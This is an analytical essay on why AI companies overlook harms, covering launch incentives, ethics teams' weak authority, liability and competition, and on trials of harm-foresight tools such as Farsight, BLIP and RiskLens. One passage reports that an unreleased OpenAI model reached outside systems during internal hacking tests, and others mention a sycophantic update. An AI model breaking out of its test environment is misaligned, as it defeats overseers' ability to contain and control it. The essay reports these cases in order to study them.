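Product managers usually control a product's budget and schedule, and their superiors judge them on whether it ships on time. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, product teams work to goals that run from two weeks to three months. A check that takes a month and might then require new training data doesn't fit that schedule. Teams therefore tend to ask for ethics advice after they have trained the model, when any serious suggestion means a delay. Participants in both studies said that early advice caused much less friction.

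One applied scientist joined a major launch with three months to go and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Similarly, many technology companies judge teams by how much they raise a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as monthly users or revenue. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues was assigned to show that a company should slow down parts of its platform. To persuade anyone, his team had to prove that harm from the platform would cost the company more money than slowing it down would. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

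OpenAI adopted this kind of measurement fairly late. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. Two years later, the company based its decision to release the GPT-4o update partly on such figures.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack said he had written that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

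A growth target doesn't prove that anyone gave up safety to meet it, and OpenAI was adding protections for distressed users at about the same time. Its spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but a daily-user count includes both the pupil who returns for help with algebra and the one who returns at one in the morning because he has nobody else to talk to. If the makers of the study-help chatbot had a 5% target, closing it at ten would make the target harder to reach, and whoever proposed the closure would have to justify it.

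### Advice without authority

Ethics staff can usually measure a problem without anyone's permission, but fixing it means changing a product that belongs to another team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that their participants had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. In one case, an ethics team working on a generative AI product wanted to block some sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers. The product team considered answering those requests a selling point, so it kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

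Even measuring a product's faults can require favours from colleagues. One participant had no access to a test version that behaved like the real product, and had to write a program to collect the real product's answers from outside. Another said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret from colleagues who wanted to plan for them. People in this position learn to be diplomatic. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead, an approach that works best for faults that also annoy customers.

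Objecting also carries a personal risk. One man started the AI ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Others said the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

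Participants who had worked on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some of the faults that dominated the news after a release had been known beforehand, but that fixing them hadn't been a priority. Hindsight may have sharpened these memories. If the participants are right, though, the companies had identified the harm and linked it to a product, but failed to act.

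Several participants did not want more power and thought product managers should make the final decision, because product managers also have to consider cost and usefulness. Some preferred to release a product labelled as experimental and see how people used it. A few companies had made an ethics review compulsory before release, like a security review. Product teams at these companies had to consider harms in advance, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question test results that looked cherry-picked.

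### Reorganisations

An ethics worker without authority depends on knowing the right people, but technology companies constantly move people around. The intern who had to prove that harm cost money had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried, so he risked repeating it. Ali and colleagues attribute these moves to a style of software development that values small tasks and frequent changes of direction, and that managers also apply to staff.

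Job cuts do more damage. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interview. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 people. The company kept a separate office that sets its rules on responsible AI.

Reorganisations make it harder for companies to use foresight and also to learn from hindsight. If a harm takes eighteen months to appear, the manager who approved the launch may be managing something else by then, and the tester who objected may be working for a competitor.

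### Harm that nobody sees

Ethics staff struggle to get credit for preventing harm because their success has no visible result. One of them told Ahlawat and colleagues that a warning about possible harm can't compete with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric" by the end of the quarter.

A crisis reverses this. Once newspapers have a story, executives want an immediate fix, and ethics teams can make changes they could not have made a month earlier. Some teams deliberately prioritize these emergencies because visibly fixing one helps them get staff and money. In effect, the company rewards rapid hindsight and so encourages more of it. The fixes can also be crude. One company introduced a list of banned words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems.

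### An invented example of who pays

Unlike the incentives discussed so far, which affect people inside a company, ethical debt affects the company as a whole, because outsiders bear part of the harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm could delay a launch by a month to fix a fault. The delay would cost the firm $300,000 and remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, of which the firm would have to pay a fifth, or $2 million. The expected harm is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, so the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole. But the firm's own expected bill is only 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, so it can expect to save $200,000 by launching without the fix, even if no one at the firm wishes anyone harm.

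Changing who pays can change the decision:

| Situation | Cost to the firm of waiting | Expected cost to the firm of launching | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays a fifth of the harm | $300,000 | $100,000 | Launch |
| It pays for all the harm | $300,000 | $500,000 | Wait |
| It pays a fifth, and an accident would also drive away $5 million of business | $300,000 | $350,000 | Wait |
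| It has only $1 million and would go bankrupt | $300,000 | $50,000 | Launch |

With these figures, the firm prefers to wait once it has to pay for more than 60% of the harm. Reputation can have the same effect as liability, but only if customers hear about the accident and care about it. A gradual harm that nobody traces to the product costs the firm nothing through either liability or reputation.

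The right choice also depends on how likely the accident is. If the chance were under 3%, waiting would cost more than it saved, and the firm would be right to launch. Above 15%, even a firm that pays only a fifth of the accident's cost would choose to wait. Between 3% and 15%, launching is in the firm's interest but not the public's. A real company seldom knows whether its risk is 2% or 10%, and a manager who wants to launch has an incentive to believe the lower number.

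The example also leaves out the users, who lose a month of a useful product if the firm waits. If that month is worth more than $200,000 to them, launching is better for society after all.

### Competition

A competitor makes delay more expensive. Suppose customers who can't get the invented firm's product this month sign up with a competitor and stay there, raising the cost of the delay from $300,000 to $900,000. The firm would then launch even if it had to pay for all the harm. But most of the extra $600,000 isn't a loss to society, because the competitor gains it.

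In a March 2023 email seen by The New York Times, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. Microsoft was then racing Google to add AI to its products. He thought that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

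One executive's email isn't company policy, and its advice is sound for many faults, such as a clumsy menu. But the advice only works if somebody has already worked out which faults can be fixed later and which can't, and that is a form of foresight. A team that followed the email would be tempted to skip that step.

Competition can also affect written safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. Their worry is reasonable, because two companies with the same clause could each cite the other's lapse as a reason to adjust its own requirements.

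### Whether a written warning is a liability

US law gives companies some reason not to look for dangers, because what they find can be used against them in court. Ignorance is a weak defence, since a court can find a company negligent over a danger it should have known about. But in California, for example, a jury can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if the company consciously disregarded people's safety. An internal warning that managers ignored is good evidence of that. In the Raine case, some of the most damaging allegations rest on OpenAI's own automated flags.

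The economist Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such evidence in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 mock jurors considered cases in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more heavily if it had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at stake, even though a careful company ought to do that analysis.

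There is also some testimony that companies respond to the danger by restricting research. In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told the US Congress that after an employee leaked internal research in 2021, the company's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected the accusation and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since 2022. The evidence that lawyers discourage research into possible harms is weaker for companies that make language models.

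The interviews suggest that legal risk more often helps. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had no stronger argument. One said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any amount of opposition from executives. But other work lost out. Some teams shifted from explaining AI decisions to users towards documenting compliance. A manager working on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done.

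Liability seems to push companies to look for harms already named in law, but it may also make them wary of writing down other harms. A law that required companies to keep records of what they found would reduce that wariness, because a missing record would itself be a problem.

### Whether this is still true

The company interviews describe conditions in 2023 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025, and finds that practices improved. In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their job, and testing for it depended on a few enthusiasts. From 2023 onwards, more companies had specialist posts and regular tests, and some judged staff partly on the quality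 of their safety documentation. One researcher questioned the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take ethics more seriously.

Authority and resources have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and studies from 2024 and 2025 still report this complaint. Participants in recent studies describe deadlines that leave time only for superficial checks. Start-ups do worse than large companies because they have less money and are fighting to survive. Another possible reason, illustrated by the invented firm with only $1 million, is that a company can't lose more than it has.

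The figure of 120 papers is less decisive than it sounds. It combines all the years, so it can't show whether the problem is shrinking. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence has the same weaknesses as the 2023 studies. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so they provide little evidence about the Chinese companies that now make many of the leading open models. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing.

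A more recent study, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), describes the same pattern. Practitioners in different roles and industries said that their workplaces valued speed and measurable results over sustained thought about ethics. The study attributes this more to deadlines and targets, which narrow what people consider while they work, than to indifference.

### Companies that slow down

The strongest evidence against this picture is that some companies have recently accepted expensive delays. In November 2026 OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. It had tightened them after a July incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. According to EconoTimes'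 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors its models whenever staff use them with tools, and it has concluded that isolated test environments alone can't contain highly capable models.

A company that cared only about launch dates would not have accepted these delays. But they followed an incident that affected another company and became public, so they partly reflect hindsight. OpenAI announced in September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, under pressure to show that they could be held accountable (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The timing may be a coincidence, but a bad launch does a company more harm when presidents and reporters are watching, as it does for the invented firm that would lose $5 million of business.

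Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies can create some of this pressure for one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to speed up. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

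He therefore wants the law to bind every frontier developer. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. The invented example shows why a company might ask for this. If the firm and its competitor both have to wait a month, neither takes the other's customers, and the cost of waiting falls from $900,000 back to $300,000. A leading company might also welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, so the request doesn't prove good intentions.

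*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Even if Congress passed such a law, it might not cover the study-help chatbot. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require developers to publish regular reports on catastrophic risks and hire independent evaluators. It would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. A company could meet every federal requirement on weapons and cyberattacks and still let a product manager with a target for daily users decide whether to close the chatbot at ten.

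## Trials of methods that help product teams find harms

The university researchers whom Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed said they had no method for finding out what could go wrong, although many exist. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) lists a good number of templates, checklists and software tools for assessing the effects of AI. There is much less evidence that any of them works.

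### Exercises for a group

The quickest exercise is the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has failed and take two minutes to write down reasons why. A facilitator then asks each person in turn for one reason, continuing until nobody has a new one. In some versions, the group also proposes a remedy for each reason.

*Foresight for ethical AI* (Dorton, Ministero and colleagues, 2023) recommends premortems to AI developers because many harms come from interactions between people and software, which no single specialist is well placed to see. In other kinds of projects, premortems have identified risks involving users' habits, staffing and company policy, as well as technical faults.

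Dorton and colleagues' main example is predictive policing, software police use to predict where crime is likely or who may commit it. They list four causes of the harm it did, then look for similar risks that premortems and related methods had found on other projects. Premortems had found risks similar to three of the causes: users without the skills the system assumed, people who manipulated the data, and users with no guidance on what to do with the output. The fourth cause, which many critics would rank first, was biased data. The software learned from records of discriminatory policing, and its predictions repeated the bias while appearing objective. Dorton and colleagues think a wargame would have exposed this problem.

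This is an argument from hindsight, since they chose the four causes after the harm was known and did not run a premortem on predictive policing. They also ask whether a premortem can focus on ethical harms instead of general project risks. The question matters because a team that hears "the project has failed" will think of missed deadlines and exhausted budgets, but a chatbot can hurt people while succeeding commercially. A better prompt might be "the product is selling well, and a parent is suing the company."

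Consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, avoids this problem by having teams consider consequences instead of failure. The team lists what a new feature might do, intended or not, and marks the effects it wants to encourage and those it wants to reduce. It then sorts the effects into those it can act on, those it can influence, and those it can only monitor. This gives the team something to do next, although it may be tempted to put awkward problems under "monitor".

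Microsoft's harms modelling is slower and more thorough. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, set it out in four steps:

1. Define the product's purpose: what problem it solves, and for whom.
2. Describe what people will use it for, and where.
3. List the people who will use it directly and the others it will affect.
4. Ask how each of them could come to harm, and which uses make that most likely.

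For each group, the team asks what these people value, how they should benefit and how the technology could hurt them. This forces the team to think about people who aren't customers, such as a classmate whom a pupil complains about to the study-help chatbot.

Casey Fiesler, who developed the idea of ethical debt, uses fiction in her Black Mirror Writers' Room, named after a television series about technology going wrong. Participants invent an episode about a plausible technology and discuss how to prevent its plot from coming true. But in *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*, Fiesler quotes a remark from her research with Shamika Klassen that people lean on their own experience unless someone prompts them very carefully. When they invent a typical user, it is almost always "a middle-class white person".

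Kristian Hammond, in his essay for CASMI, suggests that future users, rather than the product team, write the scenarios, both good and bad. Journalists would do this for a journalism tool, because they know the work and what matters in it. He also suggests changing an assumption about the business and asking what would follow. If Facebook charged a subscription, for example, it would have no reason to keep people on the site all day. If a harm disappears when the price changes, it comes from the business model, and better engineering may not remove it.

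### A day with the study-help chatbot

A team, such as the makers of the study-help chatbot, could combine these exercises in a single day before training anything. Pang (2024), in *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*, recommends starting early because people become attached to an idea once they have worked on it. Pang also warns against leaving the job to one person. In university research groups, some professors rely on their "more ethics-educated" students, while the students rely on the professors' experience.

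So the whole team attends, including the product manager who will set the launch date. The company also pays a school counsellor, a teacher and three first-year university students who used chatbots at school to attend. It doesn't invite fifteen-year-olds, because spending an afternoon thinking of ways for teenagers to get hurt could upset some of them.

The outsiders write scenarios beforehand and speak first. The engineers had expected to talk about wrong answers, but one student's scenario describes a boy who asks for help with an essay at 11 p.m., mentions that there is no point in finishing it, and is still typing at 1 a.m.

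The group lists the chatbot's uses, drawing on the stories. The chatbot is meant to help with algebra and essay plans. Pupils will also tell it about exam panic, quarrels at home and thoughts of self-harm, and some will misuse it to write a whole essay or a cruel message. The group then names the people each use affects, including the target of the cruel message, the teacher who marks the essay, and parents.

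The team then runs the premortem with the altered prompt, which asks them to imagine that it is March, the chatbot has a million users, and the company has just apologised in public. A junior engineer reads out that the app rewarded pupils for using it every day, and the lonely ones never missed a day. The daily reward was the product manager's idea. Someone tries Hammond's exercise and asks whether the team would want the reward if schools paid a flat annual fee. They wouldn't, so they drop it that afternoon without testing anything.

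Closing the chatbot at ten would shut out pupils with an exam the next day, so the group settles on a version that handles only schoolwork after ten and gives distressed pupils the number of someone to call. The counsellor worries that a distressed pupil might feel rejected by this, so the group adds that to the list too.

By late afternoon there are 46 harms on the wall. The group merges the duplicates and keeps every harm that at least one person thinks is serious and can explain. Each of these gets a test, and a result that would stop the launch. Four of them might look like this, with invented thresholds:

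| Harm | Test | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages a distressed pupil to act on a dangerous idea | The counsellor helps to write 50 long conversations, and testers run each one 20 times with a simulated pupil | Any reply that a clinician judges to be encouragement |
| A distressed pupil feels rebuffed after ten and seeks no help | Young adults who have had such nights try the late version with the counsellor present | More than one in ten say they would have closed the app and told nobody |
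| Pupils learn less because the chatbot does the thinking | Two classes study the same topic, one with the chatbot, then sit a test without it | The chatbot class scores clearly lower |
| A pupil's secret reaches someone else | Testers enter invented secrets and try to extract them from other accounts | Any secret gets out |

The product manager signs the right-hand column before testing starts. Otherwise, a team that finds three dangerous replies one week before launch will soon argue that three isn't many.

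If none of the 1,000 conversations in the first test goes wrong, the true failure rate in similar conversations is probably below 3 in 1,000, but it may not be zero. Simulated pupils may also talk differently from real ones. Still, the team started the day with the worry that "it may give bad advice" and now has named people, particular hours of the night and something to measure.

### Farsight and its trial

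Few companies would pay for a day like this every time they build a feature. Farsight, a tool from Google Research, does a small part of the same work while a developer writes a prompt, the plain-language instructions that turn a general model into, for example, a maths tutor.

Each time the developer runs the prompt, Farsight converts it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these with the numbers for more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the number of similar reports in an orange or red circle. Clicking the circle opens a sidebar with up to 30 of those reports. The sidebar also lists possible uses of the product, with a harm for each. A language model suggests the uses and sorts them into intended, high-stakes and misuse. Another click opens a tree that branches from the prompt to uses, then to the people affected, then to harms. The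 developer can add, edit or delete anything in the tree. A reduced version, Farsight Lite, has the circle and sidebar but no tree.

The warning measures similarity to past news reports rather than danger, so it may show a red circle for a harmless product in a field that gets a lot of news coverage and show nothing for a new kind of hazard.

Farsight is for people who would otherwise do nothing to find harms. While designing it, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI typically thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did.

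They then ran a trial with 42 other participants from Google: 21 software engineers, nine product managers and 12 people in other jobs. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. Next they had up to 25 minutes to consider software that detects toxic text, using one of three aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with a published list of 20 types of harm. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The participants were divided into six groups of seven, four of which also tried a second aid on a maths tutor.

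The main result was the change in the number of harms between the two unaided lists. On average, people listed 2.42 more harms after using Farsight, 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite and 0.14 fewer after using the written guide. Practice alone doesn't explain the gains, because the people with the guide had practised too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people out, since three of its users listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards. Only 14 people used each aid at this stage, and the statistical tests compared each change with zero, not the aids with one another.

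People listed about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the guide. But they could also select harms the language model had written, so the difference partly measures how many suggestions they accepted. The trial's total of 989 harms includes those selections.

Farsight Lite, the reduced version, had the larger gain on the main result, so the paper is wrong to say that the full version did better "across all measures". With groups this small, the difference between 2.42 and 3.00 may well be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the tree improves unaided listing.

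Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated how likely and how severe the harms were. Three of them rated each harm without knowing which aid had produced it. The average ratings did not change significantly after people used any of the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of the same quality.

The raters barely agreed with one another, which makes that conclusion weak. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

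κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here it was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.14 means they agree 57% of the time. One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 4, the three raters scored this harm's likelihood 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real improvement or decline.

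The most encouraging result is that people began to think about harms differently. When writing their first list, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary or a data leak. After using an aid, more of them started from a person in a situation, such as a student who gets the summariser to do an assignment. Farsight did most to encourage this, and to make people consider those who never use the product. One participant said they had moved from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about its users. That move from level one towards level two may be more valuable than two or three extra harms on a list.

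### Why a longer list is not a better forecast

Suppose that the study-help chatbot will cause ten serious kinds of harm in its first year. A team lists eight possible harms, and four of them are among the ten. With better software, it lists eleven. If none of the three additions is among the ten, the team still foresees only four, and the share of its list that comes true falls from 50% to 36%. If all three are among the ten, it foresees seven. A trial like Farsight's would measure a gain of three in both cases.

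People can also list more harms without having learned anything. For example, "parents lose trust", "teachers lose trust" and "pupils lose trust" are three entries that express roughly the same idea. Farsight describes each harm by saying who is affected and what happens to them, and participants had to write their answers in the same format, so some may have got better at using that format.

The maths tutor in the trial is similar to the study-help chatbot, so the harms suggested for it are a useful comparison. One suggestion was that pupils without the tutor might feel left behind. Another was that scammers might use it to explain complicated investments to their victims, which some participants found unrealistic. After seeing teachers on the list of people affected, one participant added that they might struggle to fit the tutor into their lessons. These harms are all possible, but none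 resembles the case of the boy who is still typing at one in the morning.

A longer list of harms is still useful if each entry takes little time to check. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each of three extra harms and finds one real danger, the half hour was well spent. But we can't tell whether that usually happens without knowing which of the listed harms are real, and the trial provided no way to determine this.

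### Tools that search more widely

Farsight relies heavily on the uses that a language model happens to suggest. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) searches more systematically, with a grid whose rows are groups of people affected and whose columns are ways the system can go wrong. For hiring software, one cell might describe a qualified applicant whom the system rejects. The text addresses the reader as that applicant and ends with "you may be harmed because", and paid online workers and GPT-3 complete the sentence.

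Separating the two kinds of error brought out different harms. Answers dealt more with demeaning treatment of social groups when the imagined software missed toxic messages, and more with lost jobs and opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. The makers of the study-help chatbot could use one column for distress that the chatbot misses and another for ordinary grumbling that it treats as an emergency. A team worried about missed distress may otherwise forget that false alarms also hurt people.

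Other tools start from past events. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) collects about 5,700 short summaries of technology's bad effects, drawn from magazines and research papers. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,672 model cards and 649 incidents to write a risk report for a particular model, with suggested remedies. Unlike the more general tools, it can distinguish between two image generators when only one was trained on pornography. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches 10,443 products with 2,034 past incidents by shared features, such as the technology, the setting and the intended users.

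| Tool | Who tried it | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | Nine responsible-AI professionals | Reviewed generated harms for five invented systems | Found harms they believed they would have missed |
| BLIP | 15 computer science researchers | Nine listed harms in their field and six looked for harms relevant to their own projects | The nine added seven harms each, on average, after memory and web searches |
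| RiskRAG | 50 developers, then 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals | Made the case for a model to be used in hiring, then chose between models for media work | 74% of the first group preferred it to an ordinary model card, and the second group chose more cautiously |
| RiskLens | 21 students and researchers familiar with AI | Drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, before and after using the tool | Rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales |

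The nine researchers listed an average of 6.11 harms from memory, then found 3.88 more by searching online and another 7.00 with BLIP, always in that order. Coming last put BLIP at a disadvantage, because people had already listed the obvious harms. They also spent the most time with it, but they still found more new harms per minute with BLIP (about 0.67) than with the web search (0.47). However, BLIP is a catalogue of answers, so people who read it will naturally write some of them down.

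One participant had written more than five papers on social media and mental health. From memory, this researcher discussed loneliness and body image, and then searched the web for depression and schizophrenia. The researcher got to privacy, bots and free speech only by using BLIP's categories. Expertise seems to have narrowed the search, so a company whose only outside adviser is an expert on one harm may miss others.

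Buçinca and colleagues found that most of their 4,113 generated harms were at least sensible, and classed only 7% as nonsense or not really harms. They also found that online workers and GPT-3 together covered more types of harm than either did alone. For the hiring system, each source alone produced about 11 types per affected group, and the two together produced 13.6. But pooling the sources also doubled the number of answers for each cell, so some of that increase would have come from collecting twice as many answers from either source. All five systems made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether to approve a loan, so it's unclear how well such a grid would suit an open-ended conversation.

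The RiskRAG study came closest to testing a decision, because its second group of participants had to choose between models and explain their choice, but the choice had no consequences for anyone. The tool also depends on what developers write in model cards, and most of what they write about risk lacks detail or is copied.

Tang and colleagues tested whether RiskLens finds more relevant incidents than a simple text comparison. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's results in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens returned an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simple method returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge. However, GPT-4o had also produced the ratings used to train RiskLens, so the tool was trained to match the preferences of the model that judged it. One of the researchers agreed with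 GPT-4o on 43 of 50 comparisons, which is more reassuring but isn't an independent check.

The trained system did about as well on products that appeared during the following 20 months, so it kept finding incidents that GPT-4o considered relevant. But an incident can be relevant to a product that never has a similar incident. For a harder test with the same data, researchers could take a product from 2023, run RiskLens with only the incidents known at the time, record its warnings, and then check whether that product or its close competitors appear in later incidents.

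The participants' own ratings are weaker evidence. In one session of 90 minutes to two hours, they drew a plan, used the tool, revised the plan and rated the revision as better. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no comparison group that spent the same time reading news stories or simply thinking, and no independent raters assessed the plans.

### Whether anyone followed a real product

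None of these trials followed a product to release to see whether the listed harms occurred or whether the design had changed. Farsight's participants worked on four stock examples. The student teams in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) filled in official-style questionnaires for invented video chatbots, one of which interviewed job applicants.

The closest trial is BLIP's second study, in which six doctoral students looked for harms relevant to their own research. They saved an average of 7.67 articles each in about 13 minutes. One student was adding users' preferences to a model and hadn't expected any bad consequences. After reading that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, this student thought the team should perhaps consider the feature further. Another student later reported going back to read the saved articles in detail. The study didn't record whether either project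 changed.

The Farsight paper shows how its software works through an invented user who gives up a design. Rosa, an English teacher in Vietnam, is building a tool to comment on her pupils' essays. She works through the possible harms, decides that they outweigh the convenience, and stops. In the actual trial, several people proposed safeguards such as appeals and human review, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature. All of them were discussing a product that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing by changing it.

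A better trial is feasible. A company with forty teams about to build chatbots could randomly pick twenty to hold a session like the one described above. All forty would submit a dated, sealed list of the harms they expected. Outside testers who hadn't seen the lists would then run the same tests on every finished product. The company could count how many of the failures each team had listed, and how many design changes came from the sessions. Serious injuries would hopefully be too rare to compare, so the company would have to compare failed tests instead. The count of design changes would matter most, because a team can foresee a harm but lack the authority to act on it.

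### Long lists and familiar harms

AHA! listed an average of about 820 possible harms for each system. At one minute each, reading them would take nearly 14 hours. The professionals who tried it observed that it replaced the problem of thinking up harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. Farsight's lists were much shorter, but one participant still felt scared and overwhelmed. Another felt anxious because they couldn't do much about the misuses they had learned about, and a third warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it on the wrong things.

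Hospital staff similarly stop responding to alarms, including those that matter, when most require no action. Farsight gave no advice on reducing the harms it displayed, although Wang and colleagues added links to safety resources after the trial. RiskLens does suggest remedies, but users rated it higher for helping them consider a broad range of risks (4.24 on average) than for helping them set priorities (3.52).

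Farsight's raters agreed on the severity of harms only slightly more often than they would by chance, so if a team ranks harms and keeps the worst, the result may depend mostly on who does the ranking. Averaging the scores makes this worse, because a harm that one person rates 4 for a good reason and two people rate 1 out of ignorance ends up near the bottom. The imagined session therefore kept any harm that one person could explain. This rule produces a longer list than averaging would, and a team with little time will have to shorten it by asking for a concrete account of who gets hurt, when, and how the product contributes, which rules out many vague entries.

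Another complaint is that software suggests harms everyone already knows. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of 514 AI technologies and asked for one harm from each. They judged more than 99% of the answers very plausible. But economic harms, such as lost jobs, made up 25% of the answers, compared with 10% of the harms in news coverage of the same technologies. GPT-4 never mentioned the difficulty of detecting AI-generated content or the safety of autonomous vehicles and drones, two categories that appeared in the news.

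The gap is real but easy to exaggerate. Those two categories accounted for only about 16 of the 514 news examples, and news coverage has its own biases. GPT-4 also had to give a single answer for each technology, which favours the most obvious harm, and it might have mentioned the missing harms if asked for ten. The model is now old, and newer ones may do better. A much smaller model trained on news reports produced a mix of harms closer to that in the news, though 9% of its answers weren't harms.

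The instructions to the model can also narrow its suggestions. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) adds risks to a group's online whiteboard, and its prompt requires the model to put each one into one of six categories from DeepMind. These closely match the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues set out in 2021. A harm that fits none of them is therefore less likely to reach the whiteboard. However, the prompt is very good at showing how specific a risk should be. It gives "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer, and asks for something like "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". These examples show the difference between level one and level two, and a human facilitator could use the same instruction.

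Familiar suggestions are also more useful than the complaint implies. Researchers knew about sycophancy, for example, long before OpenAI released a sycophantic update. Even obvious suggestions will teach something to a prompt writer who has never considered harm. A familiar harm, such as a privacy breach, may also occur in a new setting. RiskLens matched a digital wallet with a privacy failure at Character.AI, where users had been able to see other people's private conversations. The makers of a wallet might not think to learn from a chatbot. Tools that rely on past incidents will do less well with dangers that have no precedent.

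### People who were not in the room

The people who tested these tools were mostly engineers, designers, researchers and students. Several of Farsight's participants noticed that their own perspective was limited. One admitted to taking "a very American-centric point of view", and hadn't considered that a government might use the toxicity detector to monitor people's phones. Participants in the RiskLens study asked for the tool to compare vulnerable groups and national laws too, and Tang and colleagues added both.

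Hiring a crowd to imagine harms is of limited help. The online workers who completed the sentences for AHA! all lived in North America, and only 15% of those who answered the question believed that an AI system had ever harmed them, so most of them, like the engineers, were imagining other people's troubles. A language model can write in the voice of a frightened pupil, but it can't supply what such pupils left out of the texts it was trained on.

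Asking the people affected is the obvious remedy, but three articulate university students can't represent all pupils, and the pupils most at risk may be the least willing to discuss it with a company. Those consulted can also end up doing unpaid work for a product they never wanted. None of the trials compared a list of harms by pupils and counsellors with one by engineers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

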